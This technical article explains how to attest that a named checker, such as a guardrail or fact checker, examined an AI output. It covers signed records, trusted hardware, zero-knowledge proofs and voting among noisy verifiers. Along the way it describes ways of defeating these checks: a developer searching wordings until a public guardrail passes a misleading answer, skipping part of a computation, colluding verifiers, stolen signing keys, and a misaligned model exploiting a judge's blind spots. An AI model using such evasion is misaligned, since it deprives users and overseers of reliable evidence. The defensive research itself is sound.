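# Noise-resilient attestation of checked AI outputs

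## What does an attestation that an output was checked claim?

An attestation of a checked output is evidence that a named verifier examined one particular output of a learned system, such as a language model. A third party can check this evidence, which is usually a signed record or a mathematical proof. People who use an AI system over a network have little other evidence that an output was checked. They see the answer, and perhaps the developer's assurance that a safety filter or fact checker examined it first, but they cannot see the machine that ran the check. Noise weakens the attestation because the verifier may judge wrongly and because honest runs of the same computation may give different results. A noise-resilient attestation provides a stated strength of evidence despite both problems.

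No single established protocol is called "noise-resilient attestation of checked AI outputs." The parts come from hardware attestation, in which a processor signs a description of the code it ran; verifiable inference, the study of how to show that a model computed an output as claimed; measurements of how often AI judges err; and interactive proofs, a branch of complexity theory.

Suppose someone asks an online agent (a language model that can search and use tools on its own) whether two medicines are safe to take together. The agent answers "Yes, at the usual doses" and attaches a record that version 2.1 of a fact-checking program examined the answer and passed it. Software engineers already exchange similar records. SLSA's *Verification summary*, part of a specification for securing the software supply chain, defines a signed file in which a verifier declares a piece of software PASSED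 or FAILED. The file identifies the software by a short fingerprint of its contents, names the verifier, and points to the policy the verifier applied. For AI, *AIR v1* (2026), a draft in the document series of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) but not a standard, proposes a signed receipt for a single model run.

### Five claims in one record

The man with the two medicines is likely to read the record as one statement, "this was checked". It bundles five:

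1. Binding: the record belongs to this answer to this question.
2. Execution: version 2.1 of the fact checker ran, and not some other program.
3. Fidelity: the run went as specified, with nobody tampering and no hardware fault.
4. Correctness: the pass was right, and the two medicines are indeed safe together.
5. Fitness: this fact checker was an appropriate verifier for a question about medicines.

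An attestation bound only to the text of an answer could be reused with a different question. For example, "Yes, at the usual doses" is a true answer about many pairs of medicines, but its attestation could be attached to a question about a dangerous pair. The receipt in *AIR v1* prevents this by covering both the input and the output.

A check can satisfy execution but not fidelity if the right program runs in the wrong conditions. For example, a fact checker that sends its questions to a language model over the internet depends on whoever runs that model, and they could substitute a cheaper one. A check can also satisfy correctness but not fitness. A filter for abusive language may correctly pass the agent's answer because it is polite, but the man learns nothing about his medicines from that verdict.

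*KNOX* (2026), a hardware-assisted sandbox for generative models, defines each of its attestations by four separate entries: the values it binds, the computation that runs, the signed statement it produces, and the conclusion a reader may draw after verifying the signature. The fourth entry is especially useful because it requires the designer to write down the limits of the evidence.

### Who takes part, and who may cheat

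The prover, in the example the developer who runs the agent, presents the output and the evidence for it. The verifier, here the fact checker, judges the output. The relying party reads the attestation and decides whether to trust the answer. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is the IETF's reference description of remote attestation. It defines nearly the same three roles but calls the prover the "attester". In its passport model, which fits the example well, the attester gives evidence to the verifier, receives a result, and shows that result to relying parties, as a traveller shows a passport at a border. Other work uses "verifier" differently. Papers on hardware attestation often use it for the person who reads the attestation, and in an interactive proof it means the side that questions the prover.

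Birkholz and colleagues list three ways in which the passport process may fail: the verifier withholds a positive result, the relying party rejects the result under its own policy, or nobody can reach the verifier. They don't list a mistaken positive result, which is understandable because much of the appraisal they have in mind compares a measurement of a device with a known-good value, and a program seldom gets such a comparison wrong. Appraising whether a sentence about medicines is true is much harder.

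The prover, here the developer, is the most obvious party to distrust, since it may skip the check to save money, edit the answer after the check, reuse an old record, or search for a wrong answer that passes. Protocols differ more in what they assume about verifiers. SLSA states that its record does not protect against a compromised verifier, and leaves consumers to choose carefully whom they trust. *RAILS* (2026), a protocol for settling transactions between commercial agents, assumes that a verifier correctly reports which evidence it relied on, and treats verifiers that misreport it as a separate class of adversary. *VeriLLM* (2025), a framework for checking model runs on a decentralised network, goes further by allowing each verifier to be dishonest with a fixed probability and dishonest verifiers to collude. The relying party has no reason to deceive itself, but may want to learn things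 the developer wants to keep private, such as the agent's instructions or the model's weights.

*Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that a customer must be able to verify the evidence with an independent tool, outside the vendor's systems, because otherwise the customer has to rely on the party under suspicion.

### What a signature supports, and what it takes to go further

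A hash function turns data of any length into a fixed-size digest, according to *Hash Functions* from NIST, the US standards institute. Approved functions are collision resistant, meaning nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. If a record contains the digest of a question and its answer, nobody can feasibly find a different pair that has the same digest.

A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, it provides assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody changed the information afterwards. The recipient can also show the signature to a third party as evidence of who signed.

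Together these two tools solve the problem of binding, and they add little time. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) have the service that hosts an agent sign a record containing the digest of each output, an expiry time, and a nonce, a random number used once so that a reader can detect a replayed record. The agent never holds the signing key. In their live test on a local machine, the full set of evidence, which also covers who delegated work to whom, raised the average time for a task from 770.8 to 813.1 milliseconds. Liu and Yu note that the checks establish only integrity and origin, so if an attacker steers the agent into producing a harmful output, the record still attests to that output.

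As evidence that a check was run, a signature gives the relying party only the signer's word and identity. That may be enough if the fact checker's operator holds the key and is honest. If the developer holds it, "the witness is also the suspect", as Sokolov (2026) writes in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*. A developer can swap the model or switch off a filter and still produce well-formed, correctly signed records.

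A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated area of a processor that can supply evidence from a layer below the developer's software. When it loads a program, it computes a digest of the code, called a measurement, and it later signs a statement containing that measurement and a digest of the input and output. A reader with the program's source code can compute the expected measurement and compare the two. Sokolov tried a related arrangement on an emulated security chip. When he replaced the digest that stood for the deployed model, the signature still verified but the measurement no longer matched the reference value, which exposed the swap. The emulation shows that the protocol works, but it doesn't test real hardware. Even on real hardware, the reader has to trust the manufacturer, and the measured program must not let anything bypass the check. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026)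 build such a system for safety filters in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, and they warn that nobody should advertise it as proof of safety.

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a reader that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. *Self-Proving LLMs* (Gozon and Tian, 2026), notes from a lecture by Shafi Goldwasser and Orr Paradise at MIT, explains it with a map-colouring puzzle. A prover claims to have coloured the points of a network with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. He locks each point's colour in a digital box, the verifier picks one line at random, and the prover opens the two boxes at its ends. If no valid colouring exists, at least one of the $|E|$ lines must join two points of the same colour, so the verifier catches him with probability at least $1/|E|$. After $|E|^2$ independent rounds, his chance of avoiding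 detection is at most $e^{-|E|}$. He shuffles the three colours before each round, so the verifier learns only that the two revealed colours differ.

In machine learning, the statement is usually about a computation. *Zero-Knowledge Proof-based Verifiable Decentralized Machine Learning in Communication Network* (2023), a survey, defines a valid scheme as one that accepts a prover who honestly completed the given task on the given input, and almost never accepts a malicious one. Such a scheme covers execution and fidelity without special hardware. But if the task is to run a fact checker on an answer, and the fact checker passes a wrong answer, the proof is still valid.

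### Soundness, completeness and two kinds of noise

Two numbers describe how well a proof protocol works. The soundness error is the highest probability that it accepts a false claim, whatever the prover does. The completeness error is the highest probability that it rejects a true claim from an honest prover. Gozon and Tian's definition requires a completeness error of zero and a soundness error of at most some $\delta$. Both numbers depend on the claim. The same protocol may have a soundness error too small to matter for "the fact checker returned a pass" but no useful bound on it for "this answer is correct", which Gozon and Tian also consider.

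The gap between those claims is judgement error, meaning a wrong verdict from a verifier that ran as intended. The verifier can pass a bad output (a false accept) or fail a good one (a false reject). Error rates can be high. In a test by Jin and colleagues, a widely used safety filter caught only 54% of the unsafe examples. The type of error matters to someone who sees only passes. *Graph Connectivity with Noisy Queries* (2022), a theoretical study of algorithms that rely on unreliable answers, treats one-sided errors separately. If a source errs only by answering "no" when the truth is "yes", every "yes" is certain to be correct. Similarly, users could trust a pass from a fact checker that never passed bad answers, even if it irritated them by sometimes failing good ones.

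Execution noise is a difference between honest runs of the same computation. A language model usually picks its words by sampling, and even without sampling, processors that add numbers in parallel may add them in a different order, which changes the rounding. As Sokolov notes, a third party who re-runs the model may therefore fail to reproduce a genuine output. To allow for this noise, *VeriLLM* assumes that there is a hidden true result, that honest results fall within a small radius $\rho$ of it, and that a verifier who skips the work and guesses lands within $3\rho$ of it only with a small probability $\mu$. Two honest results then lie at most $2\rho$ apart, and anything within $2\rho$ of an honest result lies within $3\rho$ of the true one. A comparison with tolerance $2\rho$ therefore passes honest work and catches nearly all guesses.

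A tolerance of this kind does not address judgement error. A fact checker that gave bit-for-bit identical results on every machine would have no execution noise but could still be wrong about the medicines. In practice, execution noise and judgement error are hard to tell apart after the fact. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on verifying international agreements, points out that a failed check does not show whether someone cheated, a stray particle flipped a bit, or the evaluation software misjudged an unusual case. Cheats can blame malfunctions if inspectors excuse every mismatch, but honest parties will abandon the arrangement if inspectors punish every one.

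How errors are distributed matters at least as much as how many there are. Independent errors are easy to handle, because a checker can ask the same question repeatedly and take the majority answer. *Learning-augmented Maximum Independent Set* (2024) uses this method with a source that answers each yes-or-no question correctly with probability somewhat above one half, independently each time. If the source is right 70% of the time and is asked the same question 100 times, the probability of a wrong majority is at most about 1 in 3,000, by Hoeffding's inequality.

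Persistent errors recur each time somebody asks the same question, so repeating the question doesn't help. Trained judges are prone to such errors. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how a model that learns from flawed human judgements can come to systematically approve subtly incorrect outputs. AISI also worries that a capable but misaligned model would find and exploit these blind spots. The errors are then adversarially placed, meaning they fall where they do the most damage, so an average error rate is a poor measure of their effect. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), a paper on proof protocols that consult human judgement, adopts a condition suited to this case. It calls a computation robust if its result stays the same when any small fraction of the judgements changes, regardless of which ones.

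### The goal

These terms allow a precise statement of what a noise-resilient attestation should achieve. Let the verifier err at a rate of at most $\varepsilon$, under a stated assumption about how its errors fall, and let honest runs differ by a bounded amount. Then two conditions should hold for every question:

- Whatever the prover does, the probability that a bad output obtains a valid attestation is at most a stated $\delta$.
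- When an honest prover presents a good output, it obtains a valid attestation with probability at least $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is small.

The second condition rules out a verifier that rejects everything, which would satisfy the first perfectly. Most of the difficulty comes from the words "whatever the prover does". Suppose the fact checker passes 10% of wrong answers, independently of one another. A developer who may submit 20 different wrong answers and show only a success will get a pass with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, and every record he shows will be genuine. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* points out that every record in a set may verify even though the set is incomplete. Here, the missing records are those of up to 19 failures. Persistent errors make the problem worse. A developer who knows one wrong answer that the fact checker always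 passes needs only one attempt, so $\delta$ for that question is 1, however small $\varepsilon$ is.

So a low error rate on ordinary outputs is not enough for a low $\delta$. It must be combined with something else, such as a limit on attempts, a computation that can tolerate some wrong judgements, or a kind of claim for which a sound proof exists. Current record formats do not require $\delta$. SLSA's result field holds PASSED or FAILED, though producers may add fields of their own. In *RAILS*, a verifier may also abstain or mark an output as disputed. It attaches a confidence between 0 and 1 to each verdict, which the protocol can weight by a separate estimate of that verifier's reliability. That confidence is the verifier's own estimate for one verdict, and it does not bound what a determined prover could get the verifier to accept.

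## How can a developer prove that a named check ran on this output?

The developer of the medicines agent has two ways to prove that version 2.1 of the fact checker ran. It can run the fact checker inside a trusted execution environment and have the hardware sign a description of the program, or it can produce a mathematical proof that the fact checker's model computed the verdict. The hardware makes the user wait roughly a third longer, and the user has to trust whoever makes or runs it. The mathematical proof needs no trusted hardware, but producing it takes tens of times as long as the computation.

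### Running the check inside a TEE

Jin and colleagues start from a conflict of interest. The user wants to know exactly which guardrail (a program that inspects what an agent reads, does and writes, and blocks whatever breaks its rules) ran on a response. The developer wants to hide the agent, because its instructions are a trade secret. If the TEE measured the agent and the guardrail together, no outsider could recompute the measurement. In their system, Proof-of-Guardrail, the TEE therefore measures only the public part:

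1. The developer puts the guardrail and its settings inside a wrapper program and publishes the source code.
2. The TEE loads the wrapper and computes its measurement, $m$.
3. The wrapper loads the private agent as secret data. Because the agent arrives after the measurement, it leaves $m$ unchanged.
4. A user sends a request $x$. The wrapper passes it to the agent, applies the guardrail to the agent's inputs, tool calls and outputs, and releases a response $r$.
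5. The wrapper computes $d = \mathrm{Hash}(x, r)$ and obtains from the TEE a signed document containing $m$ and $d$.
6. The user checks that the signature leads back to the TEE's operator or manufacturer, that $m$ matches the published source code, and that $d$ matches the request and response.

Anyone can read the wrapper's code and see that it requests a signature only for responses that have gone through the guardrail. So if all three checks succeed, the user can conclude that the guardrail ran on this response, without seeing the agent.

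Jin and colleagues built the system for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that uses tools and answers messages on platforms such as Telegram. They ran it on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's TEE service. Inside the enclave, a small proxy server is the only route from OpenClaw to a language model, so the guardrail can check everything that passes between them.

They then simulated three kinds of tampering. After they changed a line of the guardrail's code, the measurement failed to match in all 10 trials. The signature check failed in all 100 trials where they changed a random byte of the signed document, and the hash check failed in all 100 where they changed the response. These results confirm that the implementation performs its three checks, but they are weak evidence that it would stop a determined attacker, because any sound hash function and signature scheme would catch such changes.

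The Telegram version has a gap that the general design does not. The agent requests the attestation itself through a tool call, and the signed data include the response but not the user's request, so a signed response could be passed off as the answer to a different question. That would be hard in the published example, where a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched token, because the reply repeats both the sum and the token's name. It would be easier with a reply such as "Yes, at the usual doses", which doesn't identify what the user asked about.

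The enclave slowed the guardrails and response generation by 25% to 38%, which Jin and colleagues attribute to encryption and network proxies. They report an average of 34%, although the simple mean of the four measurements they list is 30%. Their fact checker, Loki, which extracts claims from a response and searches the web for evidence, took 20.4 seconds in the enclave and 16.0 seconds outside it. Producing the signed document took another 97.8 milliseconds and checking it took 5.1 milliseconds, so the attestation itself added very little to the wait.

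The machine cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary machine that could run the same agent. That is about $140 a month instead of about $8, before any charges for model calls. The larger machine is needed because Nitro has to hold the guardrail's whole software environment in memory, including a Linux kernel.

### What the user still has to trust

A flaw in the wrapper could let the agent run commands inside the enclave and bypass the guardrail without changing $m$. Jin and colleagues suggest that the wrapper should accept only non-executable material, such as prompts, from the developer. This makes the wrapper easier to secure but restricts the kinds of agent a developer can build.

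Comparing measurements is also difficult. To compute $m$ independently, a user has to build the wrapper from its source code and get exactly the same bytes as the developer. Build tools may insert dates or file paths, which would make the measurements differ even if the developer is honest. *They don't care about this* (2026), a study of how reproducible such builds are in practice, reports that AMD's SEV-SNP provides a single measurement, but Intel's TDX has five measurement registers, four of which can change while the program runs. The user therefore also has to know which values to compare.

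A larger gap is that the attestation does not cover models that run outside the enclave. In the experiments, every model call left the enclave, including calls to the safety filter, Llama Guard 3, which Jin and colleagues reached through OpenRouter, a commercial service. The attestation therefore proves that the published wrapper sent the response to OpenRouter and acted on the reply. The wrapper can confirm that it reached the genuine service by accepting only a known security certificate, but the signed document does not show which model answered. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust such services. Because this filter consists almost entirely of one model call, users would have to take most of the check on trust.

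The evidence also depends on the hardware's signing key staying secret. This key comes from a secret held in the machine, and the vendor vouches for it with a chain of certificates (*TEE Anchor*, 2026). Anyone who extracts the key can sign valid attestations for programs that never ran inside a TEE. Researchers have extracted such keys from fully updated Intel and AMD machines (The Hacker News, 2025) and from AMD's first SEV-SNP processors (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026). *TEE Anchor* proposes endorsement by organisations as a defence. In the meantime, a relying party has reason to ask who controls the machine, since a developer who wants to cheat may own it.

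*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) applies remote attestation to AI systems that assess funding applications. The strength of the resulting evidence depends on the particular TEE, how current the list of approved measurements is, and trust in the hardware vendor. Jin and colleagues similarly trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the keys. They argue that this adds no new trusted party because the developer already uses Amazon's machines. This argument is more convincing for the developer than for the user, who may have no dealings with Amazon.

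### Signed records when several companies are involved

Proof-of-Guardrail covers one agent on one machine. Suppose the medicines agent passes the question to a specialist agent hosted by another company, and the specialist gives dangerous advice. An investigator would want to know which company released the advice and whether the first company asked for it. Liu and Yu's signed records address both questions. Besides the digest of the output, the expiry time and the nonce, each record contains the names of the agent and its host company, a reference to the parent record that delegated the work, and the number of delegation steps before it. A reader can use that number to detect a missing step.

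A record's reference to its parent is the easiest part to forge. A thief who steals the specialist company's key could sign a record naming any other company as the one that delegated the task. Liu and Yu compared three ways of linking the records. In a signed linked list, each record includes the hash of its parent. In a variant, each record includes one hash that summarises all its ancestors. Both designs fail to stop this forgery, because the parent's record is public and the thief can compute the required hash. A co-signed graph prevents it by requiring both companies to sign the link. Checking each step then takes about 499 microseconds instead of 24, which hardly matters. A more serious drawback is that the delegation fails if the parent company is not online to sign.

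Liu and Yu also submitted 27,000 corrupted sets of records, and their software accepted none. They describe this as a test of whether the software enforces its own rules and do not claim it measures security against new attacks. In the prototype, a record can be labeled as covering one conversation turn or one tool call, but the software does not number the outputs within a session, so a reader cannot detect that somebody has reordered them.

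These records also don't show that a check took place. An optional policy field could name the fact checker, but the entry would be only an unverified claim by the hosting company.

### A vocabulary for hardware evidence

Sokolov proposes to support such software records with evidence from hardware. A security chip combines the digest of an agent's recorded action with a fresh nonce from the reader, and signs the two together with measurements of the machine. The reader then summarises the evidence with two words. One concerns permission for the action and comes from the software record:

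- Authorised: the action had valid permission when the agent took it.
- Unauthorised: it had no valid permission.
- Indeterminate: the record is too incomplete or ambiguous to tell.

The other concerns the state of the machine and comes from the hardware:

- Attested: the measurements match the reference values.
- Contested: somebody examined the measurements and they do not match.
- Expired: the evidence is too old, or a key or reference value behind it has lapsed.

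This gives nine possible verdicts. Sokolov considers "Authorised, Contested" the most interesting, since the agent's own log looks clean but the hardware evidence contradicts it. His experiment on an emulated chip varied only the state of the machine. Swapping the model produced a verdict of Contested, and replaying an old signed statement produced Expired. When he attached a forged outcome to a valid statement, the software rejected it outright.

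The nine verdicts separate missing or outdated evidence from evidence of a discrepancy, which a plain PASSED or FAILED cannot do. But a legitimate software update would also produce a Contested verdict if nobody had updated the reference values. None of the verdicts indicates whether the agent's output was right.

### Proving the verdict mathematically

A cryptographic proof removes the hardware manufacturer from the list of parties the user must trust. The owner of the checking model first publishes a commitment $C_W$, a short value that fixes the model's weights $W$ without listing them. For each run it then proves a statement of the form

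$$y = F(W, x, r),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is a random seed, $y$ is the output, and $F$ specifies every step of the arithmetic. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, uses this form for the replies of a language model. For a check, $x$ would contain the checker's instructions, the user's question and the agent's answer, and $y$ would be the verdict. To bind the proof to this answer, the user would have to assemble $x$ from those parts and confirm that the proof refers to it.

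The commitment is useful only if the user knows which model it belongs to. In *NanoZK* (2026), which proves a model one layer at a time, the reader's procedure includes comparing the commitment with the announced model. Anyone can recompute Solberg's commitment if the weights are public, but if they are secret, an outsider can establish only that the same committed model answered on several occasions. That is still enough for an evaluator to confirm that the public is getting the model it tested. Anthropic suggests this use for its own proof system, FlashProve, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Another suggested use, proving that a particular model carried out a security review, is a direct example of proving that a named check ran.

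A proof is worthwhile only if checking it takes less work than repeating the computation. The key idea is to compare whole tables of numbers at one random point. A table $f$ with $2^n$ entries determines a unique polynomial $\tilde f$ in $n$ variables, of degree at most one in each, that agrees with the table at every point of $\{0,1\}^n$. If two tables differ in even one entry, their polynomials agree at a random point with probability at most $n/|\mathbb{F}|$, where $|\mathbb{F}|$ is the number of values each coordinate can take, about $2^{124}$ in Solberg's system. A run of 16,384 tokens (words or pieces of words) through a 32-billion-parameter model generates about $6 \times 10^{11}$ numbers, which fit in a table with $n = 40$. A prover who altered one of them would pass a single comparison with probability below $2^{-118}$.

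Most of a language model's work is matrix multiplication, and it fits this method well. If $C = AB$, then at any points $u$ and $v$

$$\tilde C(u,v) = \sum_{k \in \{0,1\}^m} \tilde A(u,k)\,\tilde B(k,v).$$

An interactive protocol called sumcheck reduces this long sum, one variable at a time, to one claim about each of $\tilde A$ and $\tilde B$ at a random point. If $B$ contains weights, the prover proves the claim about $\tilde B$ by opening the commitment at that point. $A$ came from the previous layer, so the prover must prove the claim about $\tilde A$ next. The proof works backwards from the output to the prompt. For steps other than multiplication, such as rounding, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a fixed table.

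Solberg's system works modulo a prime $p$ slightly below $2^{31}$, so numbers that reach $p$ start again from zero, as $3 + 6$ equals $2$ modulo $7$. A dishonest prover could therefore change the result by using an equation that holds modulo $p$ but is false for ordinary integers. Some sums inside the model reach $2^{30}$, which is close to the limit, so Solberg attaches bounds to every equation to keep both sides below $p$. With these precautions, he calculates a soundness error of $2^{-103}$, under the usual assumption that the hash function behaves like a random one.

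### What the proofs cost

In 2024 South and colleagues proposed using zero-knowledge proofs to verify evaluations of machine-learning models. Jin and colleagues still cited that work in 2026 as an example of a method that requires too much computation to be practical. For language models, *DiFR* (2025) cited 803 seconds to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model and estimated that proving a 2,000-token reply would take 18 days. This estimate assumes a separate proof for every token, whereas recent systems prove a whole sequence together.

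The computation needed for a proof now varies widely between systems. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports an average of 526 seconds to prove 16 tokens of context through GPT-2 Large, a small, old model, on 32 processor threads. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured zkLLM, a specialised system from 2024, on a larger model and found it faster. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, handles a model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for each token. An earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to the Anthropic report that Infobae describes. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving, rising to 94 times under the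 heaviest load tested. Solberg's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the computation they cover, and he estimates the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents.

| System | Model | One proof covers | Time to prove | Time to check | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM, as measured in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama-2-7B | one inference | 388.3 s | 2.36 s | 183 kB |
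| FlashProve, from Help Net Security | Llama 4 Maverick | a 1,024-token request | about 110 tokens per second | 17 s on 24 threads | 18.78 MB |
| Sable, from Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 s | 19 s on one core | 134.8 MiB |

These systems also differ in what they prove. Solberg notes that a FlashProve proof covers only one token by default, the one the model ranks as most likely to come next. This would suit a checker that gives a one-word verdict, but it would be a poor fit for a long reply. The instructions, question and answer would have to fit into 1,024 tokens, and the checker would have to be a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only part of its network for each token. Solberg's proofs cover every token of a reply and allow up to 16,384 tokens, but they are not zero-knowledge, and he estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a secret model's weights. This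 weakness matters less for checks than for commercial models, because a public guardrail has no secret weights.

Both systems avoid execution noise by proving an integer version of the model. The developer must therefore run the integer version for the proofs to cover the verdicts it uses. In Solberg's tests on ordinary text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A converted fact checker could make different mistakes from the original, so the developer would need to measure its error rates again.

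Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, aims to prove the ordinary floating-point run, and saves work by proving only randomly chosen pieces of it. If a fraction $\sigma$ of the computation is bad, $k$ independent samples all miss it with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$. A hash of the prover's own commitment determines the samples, so a cheat can make a new commitment and try again until the samples miss the bad pieces. Song allows for $2^{64}$ attempts. With $\sigma = 1/2$ and $k = 105$, the probability that any of them succeeds is at most

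$$2^{64} \times 2^{-105} = 2^{-41}.$$

The bound holds even for a prover who discards nearly all of its proofs, so it addresses the problem of repeated attempts. But the guarantee covers only cheating above the threshold $\sigma$. At the default setting, a provider may skip almost half of the computation in every response and still pass. Lowering $\sigma$ to 0.1 raises the number of samples in each of three groups from 105 to 691 and requires about 6.6 times the proving work. The system is also at an early stage, and a proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

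Song chose the thresholds to catch providers who cheat to save money, for example by substituting a cheaper model. A developer who wants a wrong answer to pass might need to alter only a small part of the fact checker's computation, and the thresholds do not rule that out. A proof of the full computation therefore suits a safety check better than a sampled one, even if it takes more computation to produce.

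A proof of a model's arithmetic does not cover the information that the model receives from outside. Loki bases its verdicts on web searches, and Song says that his system does not guarantee that the outputs of external tools are true. The user also has to trust the software that checks the proof. Anthropic's team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound, but Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match.

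### When the developer attacks the check

Proof-of-Guardrail requires the guardrail to be public so that users can recompute its measurement. A malicious developer can therefore privately test different wordings of a misleading answer until the guardrail passes one, then have the agent give that answer with a genuine attestation. Jin and colleagues describe a financial news agent whose developer finds inputs that defeat the guardrail, allowing the agent to mislead users while presenting a valid proof. An independent company could instead keep its checker's weights secret and supply zero-knowledge proofs, but the developer could still submit answers and learn from the verdicts.

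Jin and colleagues recommend that users insist on guardrails that the wider community considers best practice, because most users cannot judge a guardrail's quality from its code. They also warn against advertising the system as proof of safety. This warning applies even to a well-chosen guardrail that nobody has attacked, because it still makes mistakes.

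## What if honest runs of the same check give different results?

A third party can also test the developer's claim by running version 2.1 of the fact checker again on the same question and answer. This needs no special processor or mathematical proof, but two honest runs often don't match exactly. Suppose the fact checker scores each answer between 0 and 1 and passes anything above 0.5. If the developer's machine computes 0.5002 and the third party's computes 0.4999, the answer passes on one run and fails on the other, although both ran the right program on the right input. The third party has to decide how large a difference to accept, and a dishonest developer can exploit that tolerance.

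### Why honest runs differ

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. A machine that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. If it adds from left to right, 100.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101.

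*DiFR* describes several things that change the order of additions. A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on how busy the server is, affects how the processor groups its additions. The grouping also varies between graphics processors (GPUs) and between software versions. In a mixture-of-experts model, other people's requests can change which parts of the network handle a given token, because each part has limited capacity. In one experiment that *DiFR* cites, 1,000 runs of the same prompt through Qwen-3-235B produced 80 different outputs, even though the model always chose the most likely next token. A single changed token can alter everything after it, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it.

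Random sampling is easier to control. A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. Most serving software adds a random number to each logit and picks the token with the highest total. If both parties start their random number generators from the same seed, they add the same random numbers, and only the rounding differences in the logits remain.

A fact checker that searches the web may also find different pages on different days. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, deals with this by recording the outside information and feeding the same record into the re-run. The re-run can then show that the verdict follows from the recorded pages, but not that the pages were real.

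Specially written software can remove most of the numerical noise if both parties use the same model, program and type of GPU. The third party can then demand an exact match. This works well for an auditor who can copy the developer's set-up, but less well when providers run different hardware or write their own software.

### The price of a tolerance

The usual remedy is to measure the distance $d$ between the two results and accept the developer's run if $d \le \tau$, where the threshold $\tau$ comes from trusted honest runs. A low threshold rejects honest developers with unusual hardware, but a high one lets a developer save money by running a cheaper model.

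*VeriLLM* measured both kinds of difference. It compared the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, between a Mac and an Nvidia RTX 5090. Between 6% and 35% of the numbers agreed exactly, depending on the sample. When one side instead used a quantised version of the model, which stores its weights with fewer bits to save memory and time, fewer than 1% agreed exactly and the typical difference was much larger.

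They combined four statistics into one test and varied the threshold for each. One statistic is the share of numbers whose exponent, the part that sets the order of magnitude, differs between the two runs.

| Exponents that may differ | Honest runs rejected | Cheats accepted |
|---|---|---|
| under 2% | 5.2% | 0.03% |
| under 3% | 2.3% | 0.08% |
| under 5% (chosen) | 1.9% | 0.15% |
| under 10% | 1.4% | 0.41% |

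At the chosen setting, a service that ran 100,000 honest checks a day would fail about 1,900 of them. This failure rate is 19 times the 0.1% that *VeriLLM* gives as an example when it states its guarantees. The cheats in this test were quantised models and verifiers that skipped their work, so the 0.15% is weak evidence about a cheat who deliberately adjusts the numbers to stay under the threshold.

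### A vote among noisy verifiers

A single re-run leaves open which of the two parties is wrong, so *VeriLLM* uses several verifiers. As explained earlier, its model places honest results within $\rho$ of the true result and guesses at least $3\rho$ away, each with an exception rate below $\mu$. The vote works as follows:

1. An odd number $m$ of verifiers report their results independently.
2. The protocol links every pair of results that are at most $2\rho$ apart. Results connected by a chain of links form a cluster.
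3. If one cluster contains more than half of the verifiers, the protocol accepts that cluster and rejects everyone outside it.
4. The developer's result passes if it lies within $2\rho$ of any result in the accepted cluster.

If each verifier is honest with probability $r > 1/(2(1-\mu)^2)$, an honest developer passes with probability above one half and a dishonest one with probability below one half. With $\mu = 1\%$, slightly more than 51% of verifiers must be honest. But these guarantees are weak. For example, if 70% of all verifiers are honest, a random committee of five still has a dishonest majority about 16% of the time.

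A rejected developer can therefore appeal to a larger committee. The larger vote is wrong with probability at most $\xi$ if the number of verifiers satisfies

$$m' > \frac{\ln(1/\xi)}{2\left(r(1-\mu)-\tfrac12\right)^2}.$$

For $\mu = \xi = 1\%$, this means 63 verifiers if 70% are honest, and 261 if 60% are. In the suggested payment scheme, a developer earns 6 units for an accepted result and loses 2 for a rejected one. An appeal costs 8 more, which the developer gets back if it succeeds. An appeal is worth making only if it is more likely to succeed than fail, which should discourage cheats. A false result that passes the first vote is harder to correct, because its developer has no reason to appeal and one of the verifiers has to dispute it instead.

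The model assumes that anyone who does not report honestly has to guess, which describes lazy verifiers better than malicious ones. A malicious verifier could do the computation honestly, then report a result shifted by almost $2\rho$ from the honest results and still join their cluster. A developer's false result could then pass if it were within $2\rho$ of the shifted one, which could put it up to $5\rho$ from the truth. Several colluding verifiers could get results even further from the truth accepted. Nothing else in the model rules out these attacks.

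The protocol has a stronger defence against laziness. Each verifier commits to its hidden states before it learns which randomly chosen values it must reveal. As with Song's sampled proofs, each extra sample makes a cheat less likely to escape detection. If 10% of the values in a false computation lie outside the tolerance, 132 samples bring the chance of missing them all below one in a million. A looser tolerance would reduce that share, and at 1% the protocol would need 1,375 samples for the same assurance.

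### Comparing tokens and activations

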